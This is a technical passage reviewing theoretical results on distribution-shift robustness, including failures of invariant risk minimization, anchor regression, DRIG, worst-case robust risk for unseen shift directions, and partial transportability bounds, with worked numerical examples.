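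For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1 and two labels are equally common. Let the means for $y=+1$ be $(2,1)$ in one training environment and $(1,2)$ in the other. The sum of the two features has mean 3 and variance 2 in both, so a classifier that uses only the sum satisfies IRM's constraint, and it is right 98% of the time. If the invariant features alone allow 84% accuracy, this classifier is more accurate than the intended predictor in both environments. In a test environment with means $(-2,-1)$, it is right less than 2% of the time. A third training environment with means $(1,1)$ would rule it out, because the sum has mean 2 there, and no other combination has the same nonzero mean in all three.

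Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that a large enough set of environments suffices in a linear model, but the number they require grows with the dimension of the raw input, which is very large for images. The number Rosenfeld and colleagues require depends only on the number of environmental features. They still expect complex data to have far more of these features than environments.

For linear models, IRM has a proven advantage over ERM when a feature is misleading and there are enough environments. The proof by Ahuja and colleagues assumes that the environments differ enough that only nearly correct weights have a small invariance penalty. IRM then gets within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the correct weights with a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The result extends to polynomials of degree $p$, but the required number of environments grows like $n^p$ for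 $n$ inputs. With 100 inputs and $p=2$, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

The size of the advantage also varies in practice. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiment on digits whose colour and label share a hidden cause, IRM had a test error of 0.45, only slightly better than guessing, while ERM's was about 0.7.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

In the linear model, each environment removes one degree of freedom from the solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning fails when the features may be nonlinear functions of the input. They construct a predictor by placing a ball around each cluster of training data in the space of environmental features. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features, and outside them it uses all features, exactly as ERM would.

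In high dimensions, the balls can contain practically all the training data. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1, nearly every point lies about 32 units from the mean of its cluster, and balls with a radius of 39 leave out less than one training example in ten trillion. The few examples outside add almost nothing to IRM's penalty, and ERM's rule has a lower risk on them than the intended predictor does. The IRM objective can therefore be lower for this construction than for the intended predictor, and no realistic amount of training data would distinguish the two.

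In a test environment whose means are far enough from all the training means, almost every point falls outside the balls, where the predictor makes the same decisions as ERM. If the correlations between environmental features and label also reverse strongly enough, and ERM's classifier worked reasonably well in each training environment, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks rapidly as the distance between the test and training means grows. IRM was designed to handle this kind of reversal. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar failures for several successors of IRM, including methods that penalize differences in risk between environments.

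The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the objective does not rule it out, but not that training a neural network would lead to it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, object that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so that the features can memorize them. This limits where the theorem applies, but environments of centred and left-shifted digits do barely overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that training environments covering the whole space of possible environments would prevent the failure, but expect ERM to do equally well in that case.

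### Choosing the wrong invariant predictor

Even if the training environments reveal exactly which predictors are invariant everywhere, IRM can choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that take the values −1, 0 and 1, and a target $Y$ that is −1 or 1. A number $\theta$ between −1/6 and 1/3 describes each environment. $X_1$ takes its three values equally often everywhere, but $X_2$ is 0 with probability $1/3+2\theta$ and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. In every environment,

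$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1]=0.3\,X_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_2]=0.3\,X_2.$$

The rules $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are therefore both invariant. The joint effect of the two inputs varies with $\theta$ in such a way that no invariant rule can use both. Measured as half the squared error, the losses are

$$L(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad L(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta.$$

If all training environments have negative $\theta$, IRM selects $0.3X_2$, because $X_2$ is rarely 0 there and so is more informative. At $\theta=0.3$, however, $X_2$ is 0 in 93% of cases, and this rule has a loss of 0.497, hardly better than the 0.5 from always predicting 0. The rule $0.3X_1$ would have a loss of 0.47. More data from the same environments would not change IRM's selection, because the selected rule is both invariant and best in training.

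A different failure comes from the penalty that makes IRM practical. Kamath and colleagues reduce the coloured-digit task to two inputs, the digit's shape $X_1$ and its colour $X_2$, which are both noisy copies of a label that is −1 or 1. Shape differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour differs from it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. The table compares the losses, again measured as half the squared error.

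| Predictor | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with its original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only two predictors satisfy the original constraint: one that always predicts 0 and one that uses shape alone. The practical constraint requires only that rescaling a predictor's output would not reduce the loss, so some predictors that use colour also satisfy it. One of these has the lowest training loss of all the predictors that satisfy the practical constraint, and it relies on colour even more than the ERM predictor does. Adding training environments does not help if colour's error rate is below 28% in all of them.

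When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRM did about as well as ERM. On the original version of the task, where colour predicts the label better than shape does, IRM did clearly better. The practical penalty can succeed or fail on the same kind of task, depending on error rates that don't affect which feature is invariant.

Finite samples cause another difficulty, because observed frequencies never agree exactly between environments. In one calculation, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rate for shape in three training environments from its true value of 25% to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and changed the rates for colour by similarly small amounts. The only solution that still met the strict practical constraint was to predict 0 every time. A penalty of moderate weight tolerates such noise, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled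 way to choose the weight.

### Inputs outside the training range

The failures so far concern the choice of features. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a learner can also fail when it has the right features. In their model, the target is $Y=f(X)+\text{noise}$, where the noise may share a hidden factor with $X$. They grant the learner exact knowledge of the causal function $f$ at every input in the training range, but assume nothing about $f$ beyond this range except that it is continuous. The test interventions may move $X$ into a region outside the range. For any predictor and any number $c$, there is then a model that

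- produces exactly the same training distribution, and
- gives the predictor a worst-case risk at least $c$ higher than the best achievable.

The proof changes $f$ only where there are no training data, much as the earlier classifiers A and B differed only on right-shifted digits. A continuous function can match the true one throughout the training range and diverge from it as sharply as necessary outside that range.

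Generalization becomes possible again if any two candidate functions that agree on the training range must agree everywhere. Polynomials of a fixed degree meet this condition when the training inputs cover an interval. So do smooth functions that continue as straight lines outside the training range. Christiansen and colleagues' estimation method, NILE, assumes this linear continuation. The learner must still be able to identify $f$ within the training range. The interventions also need some restriction. For example, they may only shift the inputs, or at least one of them must break the hidden link between the inputs and the noise.

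A limit on how steep $f$ can be gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose that the slope never exceeds $K$ and that no test input is farther than $\delta$ from the training range. Two functions that agree on the range can then differ by at most $2K\delta$ at any test input. If every intervention breaks the hidden link, a predictor that is correct on the training range has a worst-case risk at most

$$4K^2\delta^2$$

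above the best achievable. With $K=2$, the bound is 0.16 at a distance of 0.1 but 16 at a distance of 1. It is therefore useful only for inputs close to the training data.

Knowing that $f$ is linear does not always help either. Suppose the intervention changes an outside variable $A$ that affects the inputs through an unknown continuous function. Setting $A$ to a new value may then shift the inputs by any amount. If a hidden factor links the inputs to the target, every predictor other than $f$ can have arbitrarily large error. Christiansen and colleagues note that $A$ can also be the label of an environment. A hospital absent from the training data is then a new value of $A$ and may shift the inputs outside the training range.

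Kamath and colleagues found a similar contrast for environments instead of inputs. Suppose that a number $\theta$ describes each environment, as the colour's error rate does in their example. If all we know is that the data distribution changes continuously with $\theta$, even data from every environment with $\theta$ between 0 and 1/4 may not be enough to determine which predictors are invariant for all values up to 1, because the distribution could start to change in a new way at 1/4.

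Two environments are almost always enough if the distribution is an *analytic* function of $\theta$, meaning its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. This result requires inputs and targets with finitely many possible values, exact knowledge of the training distributions and IRM's original constraint. For each choice of features, the difference in the target's conditional mean between two environments is also analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only at exceptional points, so almost any pair of environments will reveal a predictor that is not invariant. The result covers a colour whose error rate changes to a new value, but not a new type of manipulation, which no value of $\theta$ describes.

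### Environments drawn at random

A guarantee for most new environments requires fewer assumptions than a guarantee for all of them. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, assume that the training and test interventions come independently from the same distribution. They study linear causal models with $n$ inputs, in which interventions leave the target's own equation alone. The required number of training interventions is of the order

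$$\frac{n^4+\log(1/\delta)}{\delta'}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, features that are approximately invariant under all of the observed interventions are also approximately invariant under at least a fraction $1-\delta'$ of new ones.

The proof turns the problem into ordinary classification, with interventions as the examples. For a fixed classifier, each choice of features labels every intervention "invariant here" or "not invariant here". A learner that keeps only features that are invariant in every training intervention is like one that keeps only classifiers without training errors. Standard learning theory then bounds how often those features can fail to be invariant under a new intervention. The bound depends on the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

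Predicting well under most random interventions can be much easier than guaranteeing good predictions under every intervention. Suppose the inputs form a chain in which each variable copies the one before it, and the target depends on the last, $X_n$. The first variable, $X_1$, is always 1, and each intervention independently sets each of the others to 0 with probability 1/2. If it sets any of them to 0, $X_n$ is also 0, and predicting from $X_1$ appears to be invariant. Only an intervention that leaves the whole chain intact reveals the mistake. The probability of such an intervention is $1/2^{n-1}$, or about one in a million with 21 inputs. The learner would need around $2^n$ interventions to be sure of seeing this case, but the mistake hardly matters if the test interventions are also random. Someone who chooses the manipulation deliberately could pick this case, and a guarantee for random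 interventions would not apply.

The general bound also requires many interventions, around 200,000 before constant factors with 10 inputs and $\delta'=0.05$. For interventions that fix the values of $k$ known variables, $k^4$ replaces $n^4$. Parulekar and colleagues found that far fewer interventions were enough in a simulation with seven variables, three of which the interventions could alter. With 3 to 20 training interventions, most of the approximately invariant subsets stayed invariant in most of 100 new interventions of the same kind. A smaller proportion stayed invariant when the test interventions instead reversed the signs of causal effects at random. The guarantee also covers only invariance, and a predictor can remain invariant while its risk increases, as the rule $0.3X_2$ does in Kamath and colleagues' example.

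### What a robust agent must have learned

The results above show what a learner can guarantee from its training data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead assume that an agent is already robust and derive what it must have learned. An agent here is anything that makes a decision after observing some variables, so a classifier counts. Its *regret* is the difference between the expected utility of its decisions and that of the best possible policy in the same environment.

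They consider *local* interventions, which apply a fixed function to a variable's value, for example by setting it to a constant or shifting it. They also include random mixtures of such interventions. If an agent makes optimal decisions under all of them, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility. If its regret is at most a small $\delta$, they determine an approximate causal model, with an error that grows in proportion to $\delta$ and may hide weak causal links. The theorem has several conditions:

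- The agent must handle interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it does not observe.
- Its decision must not affect the environment variables that influence the utility. Classification meets this condition, but most control problems do not.
- No single policy may be optimal for every distribution of the environment's variables.
- The variables must have finitely many values and include all common causes.
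- Whoever reconstructs the model must know the utility function.

The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments. In one of them, a variable changes only the spread of another variable, not the expected utility, so it does not affect the agent's decisions.

The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that an agent bets on whether $Y$ is 0 or 1 and receives 1 for a correct bet. An observer wants to know the probability that $Y=1$ when an intervention sets another variable, $X$, to 0. Suppose this probability is 0.8. The observer presents the agent with a mixture that sets $X$ to 0 with probability $q$ and sets $Y$ to 0 otherwise. Under this mixture, $Y=1$ has probability $0.8q$, so as $q$ increases, an optimal agent switches its bet at $q=0.625$. The observer can then calculate $0.5/0.625=0.8$. Repeating the procedure with $X$ set to 1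 shows whether $X$ affects $Y$, and further interventions reveal the rest of the graph. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 may switch slightly too early or too late, so the estimate lies between about 0.78 and 0.82.

The agent may know which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so the conclusion also holds for agents without this information. Here, "learned a causal model" means that someone could compute the model from the agent's decisions under all the interventions. The theorem does not show that a neural network stores the model in any recognizable form.

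Low regret is also a stricter requirement than low worst-case risk. In the two-input regression of the previous section, the causal predictor has a risk of 1 under every shift, but a rule chosen with knowledge of the shift can achieve 0.36. A predictor can therefore be optimal in the worst case without the knowledge that low regret requires. The theorem does not show that a classifier robust to moved digits must have a full causal model of handwriting. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of interventions to imply less complete causal knowledge, but they do not prove this.

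The theorem implies that if the training data and the learner's other assumptions leave the causal model undetermined, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under all these interventions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a label $Y$ and a feature $X$ observed in a single environment. Even with unlimited data, the learner generally cannot tell whether $Y$ causes $X$ or $X$ causes $Y$, but it must know this to adapt to changes in both variables. Unlabelled test data can help, because if $Y$ causes $X$, an intervention on $Y$ changes the distribution of $X$, which the learner can observe without labels.

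Later work relaxes some of the conditions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the theorem to sequential decisions in which the agent's actions affect the environment. The 2026 paper studies the agent's memory rather than its policy, and examines when the effects of local interventions can be decoded from what the agent retains of its history. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that generalize to new goals rather than new environments. It also shows that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead is an exception, because it need not learn the probabilities with which its actions lead from one state to another.

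*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how an agent can use a causal model without being told which shift has occurred. The agent treats the possible shifts as interventions on the model and maintains a joint probability distribution over the shifts and the environment's current state. For a finite planning horizon, the value of acting optimally keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms for partly observed environments rely on, so they still apply.

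## How much protection is possible against shifts in new directions

Some methods are proven to protect against shifts stronger than any in the training data, provided that the shifts are in directions in which the training environments already differ. Anchor regression therefore gave no protection against shifts of $X_2$ in the two-input example. In the remaining directions, the amount of protection possible depends on what the user can assume about causal effects that the training data do not determine.

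### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from a recorded variable $A$, the *anchor*, which affects other variables but which none of them affects. It may be the label of a hospital or of an experimental batch. Let the vector $U$ list the inputs $X$, the target $Y$ and any hidden variables $H$. It follows a linear structural causal model:

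$$U=BU+MA+\varepsilon.$$

The matrix $B$ contains the causal effects among the variables, and $M$ contains the effects of the anchor. In a test environment, a shift $v$ replaces $MA$ and everything else stays the same.

The method chooses the weights $b$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[((I-P_A)(Y-X^\top b))^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^\top b))^2\big],$$

where $P_A$ extracts the part of the error that the anchor predicts linearly. If the anchor is an environment label, this part is the average error in each environment. With $\gamma=1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors that differ between environments.

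Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for every $b$ this sum equals the largest risk over all shifts $v$ with

$$vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the left side is no larger than the right side in any direction. The training data therefore determine the directions of the permitted shifts, and the user sets their size through $\gamma$. Because $\gamma$ multiplies squared sizes, $\gamma=25$ permits shifts five times as large as $\gamma=1$ does. If the anchor moves nothing in some direction, the right side is zero there for every $\gamma$, so no shift in that direction is permitted.

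One of their examples shows what the strength parameter trades off. The anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the hidden variable $H$ and the noises have variance 1, and

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1. Minimizing the objective gives $b=(\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$, which is 1.67 for least squares, 1.29 for $\gamma=5$, and approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows. The causal coefficient has a risk of 5 however much $X$ shifts. With $\gamma=5$, the risk is 4.02 without a shift and 4.43 at a shift of $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, the largest that $\gamma=5$ covers. It exceeds 5 only for shifts beyond about 3.5. Least squares has a risk of 3.22 without a shift but 5.44 at $\sqrt5$. For a user who expects moderate shifts, $\gamma=5$ is therefore a better choice than either least squares or the causal coefficient.

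The anchor may also affect the target or the hidden variables directly. Economists who use such variables to estimate causal effects have to rule this out, but the robustness guarantee holds even then. In another example, the test shift acts on the hidden variable, so the causal coefficient's stability under interventions on $X$ does not help. The coefficient predicts worse than both least squares and anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ at every shift strength shown.

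### Using changes in variance

Anchor regression learns only from changes in averages. An intervention that makes an input more erratic without changing its mean teaches it nothing about that direction. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, remove this restriction with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients, or DRIG. It minimizes

$$R^0(b)+\gamma\sum_{e}\omega_e\big(R^e(b)-R^0(b)\big).$$

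Here $R^0$ is the risk in a *reference* environment, the least disturbed one, and the weights $\omega_e$ add up to 1. With $\gamma=0$ the method is least squares on the reference environment alone, and with $\gamma=1$ it is least squares on the pooled data. Larger values of $\gamma$ penalize any rule whose risk rises when the environment departs from the reference. As $\gamma \to \infty$, the weighted average of the risk gradients must equal the gradient in the reference environment, which explains the name.

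The guarantee concerns the noise in the structural equations. If $S^e$ is the matrix of second moments of this noise in environment $e$, DRIG has the smallest worst-case risk of all linear rules over test noises $v$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\preceq S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S^e-S^0).$$

A second moment is the variance plus the squared mean, so changes in either the mean or the variance enlarge the set. In an example by Shen and colleagues, the second of two environments adds a random shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to the only input. With equal weights and $\gamma=5$, DRIG covers added shifts with a mean square of up to 3.125, but anchor regression covers only up to 1.125 because it multiplies only the mean's contribution by $\gamma$. The two methods are identical when the environments differ only in their means. Otherwise, the difference can be large when there are many inputs. With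 two environments, anchor regression can extend its protection along at most two directions, but DRIG can do so along all of them if the intervention disturbs every variable.

The theorem assumes a linear model with the same coefficients in every environment and a reference environment whose noise has the smallest second moment in every direction. Shen and colleagues also prove versions with a weaker condition on the reference. The intervention may act on the target or on hidden variables. When it does, the causal predictor's risk also grows with the shift, and DRIG predicts better in their example.

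The user still has to choose $\gamma$, and Shen and colleagues recommend basing it on knowledge of the field, or on a sample of the test data if one is available. No value of $\gamma$ helps in the two-input example, where the training environments differ only in $X_1$. The rule $X_1+1.8X_2$ has no excess risk in the shifted environment, so DRIG, like anchor regression, returns it for every $\gamma$.

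### Models that the data cannot tell apart

In their 2025 paper, Kostin and colleagues ask what any method could achieve in this situation. They assume that in every environment

$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{\star\top}X_e+\xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ is independent of the noises $\eta$ and $\xi$, which may be correlated with each other through a hidden factor. The causal coefficients $\beta^\star$ and the distribution of the noises are the same in every environment. One training environment has no shift and serves as the reference. Unlike DRIG, this model excludes interventions on the target and on hidden variables.

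The *seen directions* are those in which some training shift has a nonzero mean or variance. With $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ for the mean and covariance of $A_e$, they form the space

$$\mathcal{S}=\operatorname{range}\Big[\sum_{e}\big(\Sigma_e+\mu_e\mu_e^\top\big)\Big].$$

The data determine the causal coefficients only in this space. The average of $X_eY_e$ in a shifted environment differs from the average in the reference by $(\Sigma_e+\mu_e\mu_e^\top)\beta^\star$, because the hidden factor contributes equally to both. This difference contains no information about the part of $\beta^\star$ perpendicular to every shift.

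Given one model that fits, we can construct a family of others that fit equally well by adding any vector $\alpha$ perpendicular to $\mathcal{S}$ to the causal coefficients and subtracting the matching amount from the correlation between the noises. This change reinterprets an effect of the hidden factor as a causal effect of the inputs. The means, variances and covariances of inputs and target stay the same in every training environment, so more data from these environments would not distinguish the models.

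This ambiguity does no harm if the test shifts stay within the seen directions, because all the models in the family then imply the same robust risk for every rule. Anchor regression and DRIG can therefore have guarantees even when the data do not identify the causal coefficients. If a test shift has a component outside $\mathcal{S}$, the models imply different robust risks. The robust risk is then *partially identified*, a term from econometrics meaning that the data narrow down its value but do not determine it.

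### The penalty for new directions

Kostin and colleagues respond to this ambiguity by taking the maximum twice, first over the permitted test shifts and then over the models that fit the training data. They call the result the *worst-case robust risk*. The user must specify the permitted shifts through a bound on their second moment,

$$\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{test}}A_{\text{test}}^\top]\preceq\gamma M_{\text{seen}}+\gamma'RR^\top,$$

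where $M_{\text{seen}}$ covers seen directions, the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors along new directions, and $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ set the two strengths. The user must also state a limit $C$ on the length of the vector of causal coefficients. Without it, an arbitrarily large effect could exist in a new direction, and every rule would have infinite worst-case robust risk.

Let $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ be the part of the causal coefficients that the data reveal. The remaining part can have a length of at most $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta^{\mathcal S}\|^2}$. The worst-case robust risk of a rule with weights $\beta$ is then

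$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2+\gamma(\beta^{\mathcal S}-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S}-\beta)+R^0(\beta).$$

The last term is the risk in the reference environment. The middle term penalizes deviation from the known causal coefficients along seen directions, as anchor regression and DRIG do. The first term is new and comes from shifts along unseen directions. Such a shift changes the target in proportion to the unknown causal effect, but changes the prediction in proportion to the rule's weight. The difference between these changes is largest when the unknown effect has its maximum size and the opposite sign to the weight, because the two sizes then add up.

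A rule can reduce $\|R^\top\beta\|$ to zero by ignoring the new directions, but it cannot reduce $C_{\ker}$. Every rule therefore has a worst-case robust risk of at least $\gamma'C_{\ker}^2$, which grows without limit as the new shifts get stronger. By contrast, the best achievable risk levels off as $\gamma$, the strength of shifts in seen directions, increases.

Anchor regression, DRIG and least squares keep some weight on new directions if hidden factors make those directions useful in training. Their risk then grows faster with $\gamma'$ than the optimal risk does. Anchor regression and DRIG are optimal only in the limit of very small new shifts. If the shifts in seen directions are strong, least squares is not optimal even in that limit, because its risk keeps growing with $\gamma$ while the optimal risk levels off. If the test shifts lie entirely in new directions, so that $\gamma=0$,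 the risks of anchor regression and least squares grow at the same rate. Kostin and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation with 15 inputs and training shifts along six directions. When the test data also shifted along two new directions, the errors of least squares and anchor regression rose much more steeply than the optimal rule's. The researchers also report a similar ranking in gene-expression data.

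### The price in the two-input example

The example with two inputs makes the penalty concrete. In both training environments, the target satisfies $Y=X_1+1.8X_2+w$, where $w$ is independent noise with variance 0.36. This relation combines the causal effect of $X_2$ with the influence of the hidden factor. Suppose that the true causal coefficient of $X_2$ is some number $t$. If a test environment shifts $X_2$ by $a$, the target becomes

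$$Y=X_1+1.8\,n_2+t\,a+w.$$

The natural variation $n_2$ keeps its old relation to the target, but the added amount $a$ has only its causal effect. Because $a$ is always zero in training, every value of $t$ fits the training data equally well.

The rule $X_1+bX_2$ therefore has a risk of $a^2(t-b)^2+(1.8-b)^2+0.36$. If all the user knows is that $|t|$ is at most 2, the worst case is

$$a^2(2+|b|)^2+(1.8-b)^2+0.36.$$

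This is the general formula with $C_{\ker}=2$ and $\gamma'=a^2$. The best weight is

$$b=\frac{1.8-2a^2}{1+a^2}\quad\text{if }a^2\le0.9,\qquad b=0\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

| Shift $a$ of $X_2$ | Best weight $b$ | Worst-case risk with best $b$ | With $b=1.8$ | With $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.58 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 5.56 | 8.48 | 6.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.60 | 14.80 | 10.00 |
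| 5 | 0 | 103.60 | 361.36 | 226.00 |

The best weight falls gradually because the benefit of using $X_2$ does not depend on the shift, while the harm does. Starting from $b=0$, a small increase in $b$ reduces the training part of the risk at a rate of 3.6 and raises the shift part at a rate of $4a^2$, so it lowers the total risk only if $a^2$ is below 0.9. The best weight reaches exactly zero because expanding $(2+|b|)^2$ gives a term $4|b|$, whose slope does not vanish near zero. The lasso, a regression method that penalizes the absolute size of the weights, drops inputs for the same reason. A penalty on $b^2$ alone would shrink the weight without ever removing the input.

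Kostin and colleagues call this abstaining from prediction in the new directions. Their general theorem guarantees abstention above a certain strength, which is $a^2=1.8$ in this example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the switch already happens at 0.9.

The rule $X_1+X_2$ in the table is the causal predictor if $t=1$, but $t=1$ fits the training data no better than $t=-1.5$, so the learner cannot tell whether the rule is causal. A learner who knew that $t=1$ could use this rule and have a risk of 1 under any shift. At $a=5$, not knowing $t$ raises the risk from 1 to 103.6.

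A better worst case also doesn't imply a better result in the actual test environment. If the true coefficient $t$ is 1 and $a=5$, ignoring $X_2$ gives a risk of 28.6, while the ordinary rule with $b=1.8$ gives 16.36. Ignoring $X_2$ is better only if $t$ is below about 0.86. Its advantage in the worst case comes mostly from the possibility that the causal effect is negative. In that case, an increase in $X_2$ would lower the target but raise the ordinary rule's prediction.

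The user may be able to exclude that possibility. Suppose the user knows that $t$ lies between 0 and 2. The best weight at $a=5$ is then 1, and the worst-case risk is 26 instead of 103.6. This weight is the midpoint of the interval and would be the same if the true coefficient were 0.2. Knowing the sign of the effect thus reduces the worst-case risk by three quarters, which no amount of additional data from the two training environments could do.

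### Bounds from a causal diagram

Some users know which variables affect which, but not the size of the effects. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, derive bounds on test error from this kind of knowledge. The user supplies data from one or more source environments and a causal diagram that marks, for each source, the variables whose equations or noise may differ in the target environment. A classifier's bound is its largest target error over all causal models that agree with both the data and the diagram. These models can be nonlinear.

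An example with twelve yes-or-no inputs shows why the diagram matters. Ten of the inputs are causes of the target. An eleventh, $W$, shares a hidden cause with the target, and its relation to that cause is much noisier in the target environment. The twelfth, $Z$, is an effect of the target and of $W$, and its equation never changes. A classifier that uses the causes and $W$ is wrong at most 4% of the time in both source environments but about half the time in the target environment. Using only the causes gives an error of 20% in all three environments. Using $Z$ itself as the prediction gives an error of 5% or less in all three, although $Z$ is not a cause. Knowing that the equation for $Z$ is stable gives a user a reason to trust $Z$ that the source errors alone would not provide.

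To compute the bound, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the unknown hidden factors with a finite list of response types. If the target $Y$ and its only input $X$ are each either 0 or 1, $Y$ can respond to $X$ in four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as $X$, or the opposite of $X$. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of response type and value of $X$. Each equation that the target environment shares with a source environment constrains these probabilities, and the bound is the largest error that the constraints allow.

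The bound can be very loose. In one example, the rule "predict the opposite of $X$" is optimal in two sources, with errors of roughly 10% and 6%. The target environment has the same equation for $Y$ as the first source and the same equation for $X$ as the second, and a hidden factor influences both variables. Under these constraints, the rule's largest possible error in the target is about 96%. In the first source, 72% of cases have $X=1$ and $Y=0$. In all of these cases, $Y$ could be 0 whatever the value of $X$, with the hidden factor making $X$ equal to 1. The same cases could have $X=0$ in the target environment, where the rule would wrongly predict $Y=1$ for all of them.

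For larger problems, the paper represents the causal models with neural networks and uses gradient methods to search for the worst one. It also proposes an iterative procedure for finding the classifier with the lowest bound.

These bounds cover changes of any strength and form in the equations marked as able to change, including changes in directions that did not vary across the source environments. They do not cover a change in an equation that the user marked as stable. The diagram also has no way to specify that a change is small or that an effect is limited. In the two-input example, a diagram with a hidden common cause of $X_2$ and $Y$ would allow every value of $t$, so the bound on squared error would be infinite. The approach of Kostin and colleagues gives a finite answer there, but it requires stronger assumptions about the form of the model.

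### Synthetic environments from a single dataset

Both anchor regression and DRIG need training data that already contain differences. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can do with one dataset and no environment labels. They assume that the target equals a causal function $g_0(X)$ plus noise that is independent of $g_0(X)$, so the typical size of $g_0$'s error is the same whether its prediction is high or low.

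This gives a test that needs only one dataset. For a candidate rule $g$, each threshold $s$ defines a synthetic environment containing the examples whose prediction is at most $s$. The test compares the average squared error in this environment with the average over all examples. Yang and colleagues prove that the two averages agree for every $s$ exactly when the expected squared error is constant across predicted values. Their method squares the violation at each threshold, averages over thresholds, and adds the result, weighted by $\lambda$, to the ordinary risk.

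For finite $\lambda$, the method protects against shifts that change how often each predicted value occurs, such as when a hospital treats more patients for whom the model predicts a high risk. These are covariate shifts, whereas anchor regression and DRIG cover structural shifts, which can change the relation between the inputs and the target. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches the causal function only if a further condition holds, because several rules may have a constant expected squared error.

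The method would not help in the two-input example. The noise $u$ is correlated with $X_2$ and therefore with the causal prediction $X_1+X_2$, which violates the assumption. But the errors of the ordinary rule, $X_1+1.8X_2$, are independent of both inputs because all the variables are Gaussian, so this rule incurs no penalty. It also has the lowest risk, so the method returns it for every $\lambda$. The same happens with any jointly Gaussian data, whatever the causal structure.

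Outside the Gaussian case, the assumption allows some inputs to be effects of the target. In simulations that satisfied it, the method recovered the causal function and stayed accurate when interventions changed those effects. When several real environments are available, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty separately in each and add it to DRIG's objective. The combined objective protects against reweighting within environments and structural shifts along observed directions, but neither guarantee covers a structural shift in a new direction.

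### What a few labelled target examples add

All these methods are designed for a test environment that the learner has not seen. In practice, someone can often label a few examples from it. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies how much causal knowledge helps in that situation. The learner has many examples from a source environment, $n$ labelled examples from the target environment, and a list of subsets of the inputs that might be invariant. It fits one linear rule per subset on the source data, then uses the target examples to choose among these rules.

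What matters is the *margin* $\Delta$, the difference in target risk between a candidate and the best candidate on the list. If the source data are plentiful and the best candidate is good enough, a number of target examples of the order

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\Delta}$$

is enough to match the best candidate, where $\Delta$ is the smallest margin. The theorem also requires a minimum number of target examples, which is roughly proportional to the number of inputs but does not depend on how low the best candidate's risk is. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples can require a number that grows like $1/\Delta^2$. Before constants, a margin of 0.1 then calls for 100 examples instead of 10.

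The procedure that achieves the faster rate splits the target examples in half. It fits a rule on the first half and discards every candidate whose predictions differ too much from that rule's. If none is left, it returns the fitted rule. Otherwise it uses the second half to combine the remaining candidates into an average, discards those far from the average, and repeats until nothing changes. Its error is therefore never much worse than what the target examples alone would give, even if every subset on the list is a bad choice.

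The dependence on the margin is unavoidable. With two candidates and fewer than about $1/\Delta$ target examples, any method that picks one candidate will pick the worse one with at least a fixed probability for some pair of environments. Methods that combine or ignore the candidates face a similar limit, because for some pair of environments their risk exceeds that of the best linear rule by at least $\Delta/8$ with a fixed probability. These lower bounds hold even with unlimited source data.

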